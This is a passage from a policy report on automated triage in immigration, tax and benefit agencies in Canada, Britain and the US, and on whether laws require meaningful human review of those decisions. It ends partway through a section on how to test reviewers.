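Automation has worked well in another part of the same programme. To catch forged acceptance letters, IRCC built a system for colleges to confirm each letter. Between December 2023 and September 2025, it handled more than 841,000 letters and confirmed 94 per cent as genuine. It flagged 12,131 for possible fraud and left 28,813 for staff to process by hand. This check is simple because the college knows whether it issued the letter, so having a person read all the genuine ones would have added little. Deciding whether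 someone will leave Canada after a course is different because nobody can look up the answer.

### Britain's asylum backlog

An asylum claim takes much longer to decide than a visitor visa application, and a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. In December 2022 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear a backlog of about 92,000 older asylum claims by the end of 2023. The Home Office recruited many new decision-makers and let people from a few countries with very high grant rates, such as Syria and Afghanistan, complete a questionnaire instead of attending a full interview. Like Canada's visa software, the questionnaire mainly sped up approvals.

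The Home Office came close to meeting the target, though some claims left the backlog because officials treated them as withdrawn. Quality seems to have suffered. The share of sampled decisions that met the department's internal standard fell from 72 per cent in 2022–23 to 52 per cent in 2023–24. Inexperience as well as haste could explain much of the fall, and a decision can fail an internal check while still reaching the right result. Judges allowed about half of appeals both before and after the push, but appeals are a poor test of whether decisions became less accurate, because people who receive asylum don't appeal and the refusals that reach a judge are not a random sample.

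The Home Office then tried to save time by using a language model to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews. In a trial it reported in 2025, the summaries saved decision-makers an average of 23 minutes per case. About 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the trial.

At that rate, 10,000 summaries would save about 3,800 hours, roughly what three officers spend on casework in a year. About 900 of the summaries would be faulty, and someone would have to find them. If officers spent 10 minutes checking each summary against the transcript, they would use up more than two-fifths of the time saved, and if they read the whole transcript, they would use up nearly all of it. An asylum claim can depend on one date or name, and an officer who relies on a summary may not know which missing detail to look for.

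Canada bans the use of generative AI to support decisions on applications, but the ban depends on enforcement. New Canadian Media cites a March 2026 Toronto Star report that IRCC refused a woman permanent residence after a review using generative AI invented details of her job duties. The case shows how an officer could make the final decision, as IRCC promises, and still base it on invented job duties, though one case can't establish how common this is.

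## What has happened in tax authorities?

The British and American tax authorities also pay benefits to families, and both use software to find claimants who may not qualify. They write to those people and ask for proof that they qualify. People who don't answer usually lose the money, even if they were entitled to it.

### Travel records and Child Benefit

Britain's HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27, the weekly rate is £27.05 for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but a parent can claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

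The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families using Home Office travel records. The records come mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so someone who missed a flight can appear to have gone abroad. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not to settle where a person lived.

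HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024:

1. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants.
2. The Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.
3. Experienced staff looked these people up in the payroll records that employers send to HMRC. Evidence of a continuing job in Britain removed 527 of them, or 12 per cent. Other checks removed 79.
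4. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It eventually found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

HMRC used these results to forecast savings of £366 million over five years from about 75,000 ineligible claims. Together with some smaller checks, the work would return about £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3. The forecast number of claims was reasonable, since the pilot's 2,245 ineligible claimants would scale up to about 77,000 across all 6.9 million families. But even with the payroll check, HMRC had stopped paying 1,411 families who were entitled to the money.

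### Why HMRC moved the payroll check

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the full rollout in August 2025. They weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, because a company pension or a foreign employer can look like a British job. HMRC considered this too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

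In a written answer, *Child Benefit*, the minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament that HMRC had removed the check "to streamline the process", but HMRC told the auditors that the key reason was staffing.

The new staff proved able to do a simpler version of the check. HMRC trained them by the end of October, and by mid-November their checks had led it to restore 5,327 payments. If each check took ten minutes, checking all 23,794 cases at the start would have taken about 4,000 hours. Three or four officers, each with 1,200 hours a year for casework, could have done that in a year. HMRC instead had to handle over 22,500 calls from claimants, which would have taken nearly as long at ten minutes each.

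After the pilot, the Home Office also began searching for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for time abroad before their child was born. HMRC also sent a longer letter to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which covers most of Europe. The letter had 73 questions and ran to 14 pages, while the pilot's letter had asked 14 questions. Some people who move to these countries can keep the benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them.

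HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment. In this report's terms, that review was nominal, because staff lacked the payroll information that could have cleared thousands of families. HMRC itself thought staff lacked the competence to interpret that information.

### How the problem grew

HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week and 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. Claimants had a month to reply, so complaints lagged behind suspensions. When officials realised in mid-October that something was wrong, they had already opened well over half of the enquiries. They opened thousands more before stopping at the end of the month.

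Families in Northern Ireland were especially likely to lose their payments by mistake. Someone could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the land border, but the travel records would show only the departure. HMRC's chief executive later told Parliament that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland, or 90 per cent, were eligible (Marks, 2026).

*HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a senior HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably covered only 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. This isn't very convincing, because if 90 per cent of those people were also eligible, HMRC would have found that about 126 of the 140 matches were mistaken, compared with fewer than half in the pilot as a whole. The payroll check would have removed some of the mistaken matches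 early, but anyone who compared the results by region would probably have noticed the problem.

### Were the travel records less accurate in the rollout?

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of every match that HMRC investigated up to April 2026, including people whom the payroll check cleared before or after a suspension.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
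| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

More than 14,000 eligible families therefore temporarily lost their payments. A National Audit Office press summary gives the number as "over 8000", but that figure appears to exclude the 5,327 families whom the payroll check cleared later.

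Moving the payroll check explains why many more eligible families had their payments suspended, but it can't by itself explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54 to 38 per cent, because both percentages include the people the check cleared. Other changes probably had more effect. The five-year window may have brought in more people who had been abroad and come home. The simpler payroll check decided more doubtful cases in the claimant's favour. And once complaints mounted, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. HMRC thinks this last change accounts for the difference. If so, some ineligible people may have got their payments back by phone, and the records may have been nearly as accurate as in the pilot.

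The pilot's figure is also an imperfect measure, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants successfully appealed about 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility.

The rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the year. HMRC had expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims but found about 9,500, partly because it stopped opening enquiries in October. The estimated saving for each ineligible claim was about £6,300, almost exactly as forecast. That is roughly three years of benefit for an average-sized family, so the £60 million probably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have made in future years.

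### Why the 71 per cent figure was misleading

In January 2026, Marks told MPs that HMRC had resumed payments in 17,048 of the 23,794 cases (71 per cent) by the end of December. HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants (under 5 per cent) breaking the rules. Many people understandably concluded that the travel records had been wrong at least 71 per cent of the time. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), a call for evidence that closed in July, still used the January figure.

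Marks's letter of September 2026 shows how the results developed:

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
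| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The January figure was too high even for the date it covered. HMRC now says it had confirmed 12,800 claimants as eligible by the end of December, about 4,200 fewer than the number of resumed payments Marks reported. One possible reason is that HMRC had restarted some payments before it finished investigating the cases.

The order in which HMRC closed cases also made the early results misleading. Parents living in Britain had good reason to call quickly to get their money back, and HMRC could close their cases straight away. Those who had emigrated had less reason to reply, and HMRC waited before ruling against them. In December, 8 per cent of claimants in closed cases had been found ineligible, but the final figure was 39 per cent.

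HMRC's own forecast was wrong in the other direction. HMRC had predicted that about 64 per cent would be ineligible, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

The final figure still depends on how HMRC treated people who didn't reply. In January, Marks said that the people in the cases still open had not responded to letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC made most of its ineligibility findings over the next two months, so many probably rest on the lack of a reply. It is reasonable to infer that most of these families had left, since a parent in Britain who has lost about £2,000 a year will usually get in touch. But some parents may have been ill, moved house or found the form too intimidating. HMRC could measure how often the inference was wrong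 by asking schools or doctors whether the children of a few hundred people who didn't reply still live in Britain.

### The second attempt

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to see whether they understood the letters. HMRC moved the payroll check back to the start of the process, added ferry and rail records, and stopped investigating people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It also excluded cases where the child was born after the parent's absence. The new form has 15 questions, and most people need to answer only some of them.

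The most important change for families is that they now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. According to The Detail, HMRC had defended immediate suspension internally partly because it prompted people to make contact. It probably does, but it also cuts off people who are eligible. A family of average size receives about £170 a month, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost about £1.6 million, less than 3 per cent of the estimated savings.

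By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process, far more than a limit of 100 a week would have allowed, so it must have raised the limit again. It had closed about 650, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. If eligible people are again the quickest to reply, the final share of ineligible claimants will be higher.

Marks expects the savings to fall short of the original forecast and wants to make up some of the difference by searching further back in the travel records. The longer search period caused problems in 2025, but this time HMRC plans to exclude absences that ended before the claim began. HMRC still has little information about how its checks affect claimants. It could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average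 of about £63.

### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

In the United States, the Earned Income Tax Credit adds to the income of people in low- and middle-paid work. About 31 million households receive it through their tax returns, at a cost of $64 billion a year. The rules on which children qualify are complicated. A child must be related to the taxpayer in one of several ways and live with them for more than half the year, and if two adults qualify to claim the same child, further rules decide which of them may. Improper payments make up around a quarter of the total, according to official estimates.

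About 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014, but in recent years at least 40 per cent of the IRS's audits of individuals have been of returns that claim it. This began partly as a political bargain in 1997, when Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit in return for stricter enforcement.

Cost gives the IRS another reason to audit these returns. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), who had access to IRS records, calculated that an audit of a typical credit claimant cost $23.09 in staff time, compared with $369.70 for a claimant with substantial business income. With $1 million, the IRS could pay for about 43,000 audits of the first kind or 2,700 of the second.

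The IRS does its cheap audits by post, writing to the taxpayer about one or two items on the return, often a claimed child, and asking for documents. Checking a builder's income and expenses takes longer and needs a better-trained examiner. An agency short of experienced staff, as the IRS has been since its recent cuts, will find it much easier to keep up its number of audits by writing to low-income families. In 2014, the IRS did 94 per cent of its audits of credit claimants by post, and in about two-thirds it held back the refund until the audit was over.

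A computer program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited credit claimants. It combines fixed rules with risk scores and draws on tax returns, birth records, child custody decisions and prison records. No examiner looks at a return before the program selects it for audit.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it to compare audit rates by race. They used about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited roughly 780,000.

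To estimate the probability that a taxpayer is Black, the researchers started with the share of Americans who are Black and adjusted it for the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. In an invented example, 12 in 100 taxpayers are Black, so the odds are 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise by a factor of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 to 288 to 88, a probability of about 77 per cent. This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true.

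The researchers then used these probabilities in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a probability of 77 per cent as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one:

estimated Black audit rate = sum of the probabilities for audited taxpayers ÷ sum of the probabilities for all taxpayers

This method tends to understate the gap because each group includes fractions of people who belong in the other. It gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9.

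The second method fits a straight line showing how the audit rate rises with the probability that a taxpayer is Black, then compares the two ends of the line. It gave a ratio of 4.7. This method can exaggerate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things such as poverty, which may affect audits separately.

The true ratio should lie between the two estimates if the errors run in those directions. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina's voter records, in which people state their own race, and found that the errors did run that way. Data from six other states gave similar results, and the gap also appeared in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. It would be very hard to explain a gap this large by errors in guessing race.

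### What happens when the target changes

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap comes from differences in audit rates among claimants. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Single Black men who claimed dependants had the highest rates, more than 4 percentage points above those of other single men with dependants.

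The software had no data on race, so Elzayn and colleagues examined what it was designed to find. The Dependent Database is meant to find people who claim too much in credits. The IRS could instead look for the largest total amount of unpaid tax, including tax on hidden income.

The researchers tested both targets on almost 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random. The audits had to be random because ordinary audits provide no data on people the software did not select. In each simulation the IRS audited 1.45 per cent of credit claimants, so only the choice of people changed. The table uses the first, more cautious way of estimating race.

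| How the IRS chooses credit claimants | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest actual total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The last two rows show what would happen if the IRS knew the result of each audit in advance. Even then, it would select Black taxpayers more often if it looked for credit overclaims, but less often if it looked for all unpaid tax.

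The two targets lead auditors to different mistakes. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who didn't qualify. Lower marriage rates may be part of the reason, because someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Some had high incomes but reported so little that they appeared to qualify for a credit meant for low earners.

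Prediction errors seem to make the gap worse. When software predicted credit overclaims, it selected Black taxpayers more often than their actual overclaims justified. The birth certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns were more likely to lack a father's name, so a father entitled to claim his child may have looked suspicious because his name was missing.

The returns selected using the second target also had more unpaid tax, an average of $10,164 compared with $5,952 for the credit target, though the IRS might not collect all of it. Staff time would cost only about $310 more per audit, which looks worthwhile for an extra $4,200 in unpaid tax.

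But with a fixed budget, the IRS could carry out only about a tenth as many of these audits. On the same figures, it finds about $29 in unpaid tax for each $1 of staff time under the second target and well over $100 under the first. A manager who can't hire anyone therefore has a sound financial reason to keep writing to low-income families, even though the government as a whole would gain by paying for the more expensive audits. The comparison also leaves out deterrence, since more business owners might hide income if they learned that the IRS rarely checked them.

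### What is known about the current models

The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit. Elzayn and colleagues saw some of this information but could not publish it, and their simulated models only approximate the real ones.

Official sources contain little more about newer tools. GAO reports that the IRS uses AI in audit selection, including to help choose which organisations to audit. But 65 of the 126 AI uses on the IRS's internal list in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from public reporting. The list also left out several AI tools that, according to officials, the IRS had contracted for to help it build criminal cases.

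In September 2023 the IRS commissioner told Congress that the agency would substantially reduce its postal audits of people who claim these credits. Repeating Elzayn and colleagues' analysis on returns filed since then would show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

### Audits that nobody answers

As Elzayn and colleagues point out, the IRS's cheapest postal audits are those where the taxpayer doesn't reply. The IRS can then refuse the credit without examining any evidence. The agency's internal manual describes software that can open such an audit, send the letters and close the case with little or no involvement from an examiner unless the taxpayer responds. A low-income parent who misses a letter can therefore lose several thousand dollars without anyone considering whether the child lives with them.

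Not replying to an IRS audit letter is weaker evidence of ineligibility than not replying to HMRC's Child Benefit checks. A family that has moved to Spain has an obvious reason not to answer HMRC, but most people the IRS audits are still in the country. They may not reply because they don't understand the letter or struggle to prove that a child slept at their home for more than half the year. Elzayn and colleagues note that not replying is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean that someone is ineligible.

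Taxpayers who do reply to an audit letter can have trouble reaching anyone who knows their case. The National Taxpayer Advocate has complained for years that the IRS doesn't assign each postal audit to one employee. A taxpayer who calls twice may have to explain the case to two different employees, and someone else may read the documents.

In a 2004 study, the Advocate's office also looked at people who had lost the Earned Income Tax Credit in an audit and asked the IRS to reconsider. Of these, 43 per cent received more of the credit. On average, they ended up with 96 per cent of what they had first claimed, so the original audits had been almost completely wrong about them. The study is old, and people who ask for reconsideration probably have better cases than those who don't, so the 43 per cent figure can't be applied to all such audits. But many people with good cases never ask, and the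 IRS could estimate how many by reopening a random sample of the audits that nobody answered.

### Corrections without an audit

The IRS can also change a tax return without opening an audit. When its computers find what the law calls a "math error", it can recalculate the tax, reduce the refund and send the taxpayer a notice. The taxpayer has 60 days to object. If they object, the IRS must cancel the change and use its normal procedures to pursue the money. Otherwise, they lose the chance to challenge the change in the Tax Court before paying.

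This works well when someone has made an addition error. Having a person check the computer's arithmetic wouldn't help, and a full audit would waste time. But Congress has extended the category well beyond arithmetic to include some claims in which a child's identification number is missing or doesn't match official records, or in which the taxpayer's age or income appears to rule out a credit.

A mismatched number may mean the child doesn't exist, or only that a parent swapped two digits. The Taxpayer Advocate examined 2009 returns on which the IRS had rejected a dependant because of a faulty number, and found that the agency later at least partly reversed more than half of these decisions. Staff could have resolved many of the cases at the start using information the IRS already held, just as HMRC could have used its payroll records to clear thousands of parents.

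The right to object protects only people who know they have it. In 2021 the IRS sent millions of taxpayers math error notices about pandemic payments without mentioning the 60-day deadline for objecting, and it later had to write to them again. Congress passed a law in 2025 that requires these notices to identify the specific error and state the deadline clearly.

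## What does the law count as a real review, and how can anyone check?

HMRC denied that its Child Benefit checks used automated decision-making, on the grounds that a member of staff suspended each payment. British and EU law give people extra protection against decisions that a computer makes alone, so an agency can avoid some legal duties by involving a person, provided that person does enough. None of the main laws specifies how many minutes a reviewer must spend on each case or how many cases a reviewer may handle.

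| Law | What it asks of the reviewer | Minimum time or maximum caseload |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all relevant data (from official guidelines) | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | None |
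| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person makes the final decision in higher-impact cases | None |
| US constitutional law | The official who decides must consider the evidence | None |

### Article 22 and token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can still automate such decisions if it passes a law that protects people's rights and interests.

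Under EU regulators' guidelines, an agency can't escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve" all day. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the guidelines' warning against "fabricating human involvement". AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator, repeats their test, under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

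This covers three of the four conditions for a meaningful review but doesn't mention time. A lawyer could argue that nobody can consider all the relevant data without enough time to read it. That seems right, but a court would still have to decide how much time is enough for a particular kind of case.

The Dutch draft lists workload among the things an organisation should consider, along with practical questions such as whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and can correct its data. A reviewer might see, for example, that a suspiciously large sum is only a misplaced comma, or that an address is missing because the authorities are protecting someone's location. The draft is a non-binding tool for organisations that want to do human review well.

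Other regulators and courts have also considered more than a reviewer's formal right to disagree. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, an Austrian court ruled that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, one of the paper's examples concerns advisers who could override a system's classifications but often couldn't do so effectively, partly because of excessive workloads. The supervisor says its paper is not a legal interpretation,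 so an agency could ignore the proposal without breaking the law.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, because it didn't refuse the loan, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

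The ruling concerned two private companies, but its reasoning could also apply to a public agency whose staff nearly always follow a risk score. The court did not say what share of scores a lender must follow before it "draws strongly" on them.

SCHUFA also raised doubts about software that only picks cases for a person to examine, and the Dutch tax ministry asked the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice. The regulator's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) takes a broad view of what counts as a decision, which includes selecting a tax return for a manual check. But Article 22 applies only if the decision has serious enough consequences. An ordinary, expected check normally doesn't, even if it takes up some of the taxpayer's time and makes an error more likely to be found. Consequences that last, recur or carry over into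 other settings can be serious enough. For instance, if the tax office automatically stores a risk flag and shares it with other agencies, it will probably need a specific law allowing this.

According to the regulator, a meaningful review has to come after the software's choice but before the person faces any serious consequences. The reviewer must also understand how the software selects cases and how that selection affects the final decision. On this reasoning, an agency reviews a case too late if it stops someone's benefit as soon as the software flags them.

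The advice is less convincing about people whom the software does not select, because being left alone can also have serious consequences. The regulator considers it harmless for a taxpayer, who simply receives an assessment, but British carers whose alerts went unexamined built up thousands of pounds of debt.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change.

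### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

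Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging the question must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts, and could use them to require enough time for each case or to declare that a quick glance is sufficient.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the British regulator, distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens before a decision, from human *intervention*, which happens afterwards if the person asks for it. An agency that chooses intervention has a much smaller workload, because most people don't ask. But anyone who misses or doesn't understand the agency's letter gets no review.

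Organisations tend to overestimate how much influence their reviewers have. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* sets the test as whether a person can exercise "real influence" over a decision before it takes effect, or simply applies the system's result. When the regulator looked at recruitment software, most employers believed that their staff were making the decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software alone was making them. The finding was about employers, but public agencies have the same reasons to think well of their procedures. HMRC's denial looks weak by the ICO's test, because its staff suspended payments without the payroll records that could have changed their minds.

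### The EU AI Act

The AI Act addresses the problem through software design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, requires a "high-risk" system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

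The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support might include enough time, but the next paragraph preserves organisations' freedom to organise their own resources. An agency could therefore claim that it alone decides how many cases its reviewers handle. The better reading is that an agency may choose how to provide effective oversight but must still provide it.

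The two articles set a staffing number only for software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate.

Agencies have several more years before they must comply. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

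- Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding eligibility for public benefits and examining asylum and visa applications, come under the rules on 2 December 2027.
- Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028.
- Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

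A welfare office that starts using a tool in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years before Article 26 applies to its reviewers. Many triage tools will never come under these duties, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses does not generally cover ordinary tax administration. This gap is large, since a crude scoring rule can stop someone's benefit as effectively as machine learning can. Article 22 covers both kinds of tool.

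### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. A department must fill in a questionnaire about each system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, software may decide without human involvement. At the upper two, the process must include specific points where people intervene, and a person must make the final decision.

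The directive usefully covers software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one, and it requires departments to train their staff. But it doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend or what they must read. Each department also fills out the questionnaire whose answers determine how much human involvement it has to pay for.

The directive is an internal government policy, and an applicant who suspects a careless review must usually argue in court that the decision was unreasonable. In the Chinook cases, the Federal Court presumed that officers had considered all the evidence, which makes it hard to base a challenge on how little time an officer spent on a file.

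### Why American courts rarely ask about time

American courts once seemed likely to examine how officials read their files. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City challenged the prices that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services, alleging that he had relied on his subordinates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that if this was true, the traders had not received a proper hearing, because "the one who decides must hear".

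The Court allowed staff to take, sort and analyse evidence, provided that the Secretary considered it before deciding. A modern agency could argue that software may summarise a file on the same basis. The analogy works if the official can still judge the evidence, but it is much weaker if she can't tell what the summary has left out.

When the case returned to the lower court, the traders' lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and he had read parts of it to get the general idea. In 1941, in the last of the *Morgan* rulings, the Supreme Court said the lawyers should not have questioned him this way, because courts don't examine how a judge thinks and should show administrators the same respect.

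Later courts have mostly followed the 1941 ruling. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that where an agency has made formal findings, opponents need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can question officials about their reasoning. A short review isn't normally enough to show that. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to let opponents question a new head of the Food and Drug Administration, even though he had signed complex rules about two weeks after taking office. *Albathani*, the case about the immigration official who decided over 50 appeals in a day, took the same approach.

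This reluctance is reasonable, because if everyone who lost a case could question the official, agencies would spend much of their time giving evidence about old decisions. But the rule protects a nominal review most strongly when the written reasons look adequate, and software can now write such reasons very quickly.

#### How much process is due

American courts are more willing to ask whether an agency's procedure is fair as a whole. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

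1. how much the person stands to lose
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce an error, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost

Eldridge lost. The Court thought written medical reports made serious errors less likely, and he could still have a hearing later and receive the missed payments if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

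*Mathews* openly allows cost to limit human review, which the European laws do only indirectly. A larger caseload makes it more expensive to give everyone a hearing, which strengthens the government's case for not holding them. But the test also counts the claimant's loss, unlike a typical spend-to-save case. Frequent software errors should also count against the agency, because they make a human check more valuable. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed people accused of fraud by Michigan's MiDAS system to pursue a claim that they had been denied due process.

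### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. People tend to defer to bad recommendations, override good ones or respond to advice in biased ways. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, and that the official who approved the decision takes the blame when something goes wrong.

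Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, but he also wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed human review works in practice. The public and its representatives should then be able to examine this evidence and reject the tool.

The best reply is that some reviewers catch errors. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did, and Michigan's fraud findings held up much better when staff had taken part. Even if staff involvement explains only some of that difference, it would be hard to call it worthless. A legal duty to review also gives people something to enforce. Without one, an agency could keep using the faulty tool and remove the reviewers to save money.

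Green's alternative relies on institutions to stop bad tools, but institutions also overlook problems or lack the power to act. Australia's tribunals, for example, rejected income averaging many times without ending Robodebt.

Green is right about rules that only require a person to be present, because an agency can follow them without making anyone safer. But the weakness of those rules is a poor reason to give up on reviewers who have the time and information to disagree, as his opponents rightly argue. Both sides need evidence of whether a particular group of reviewers catches errors, and there are five main ways to get it.

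### Compare logged time with reading time

The cheapest check uses records that many case systems already keep of how long files stay open. An officer who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word file. If officers usually have such files open for 4 minutes, they aren't reading most of each one.

This doesn't prove that their reviews are bad. An officer may know from experience that only two pages matter, may have a reliable summary from a colleague, or may have read the documents on paper or in another program. In the Canadian case about the would-be fitness student, the time stamp showed only when someone had saved the notes.

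Long review times are even weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the officer does something else. Staff who know that managers track these times can also leave files open to look thorough. Checking whether the time changes with the file is more informative. If an officer spends 4 minutes on a 10-page application and 4 minutes on a 200-page one, she is probably not reading the attachments.

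### Look at the override rate

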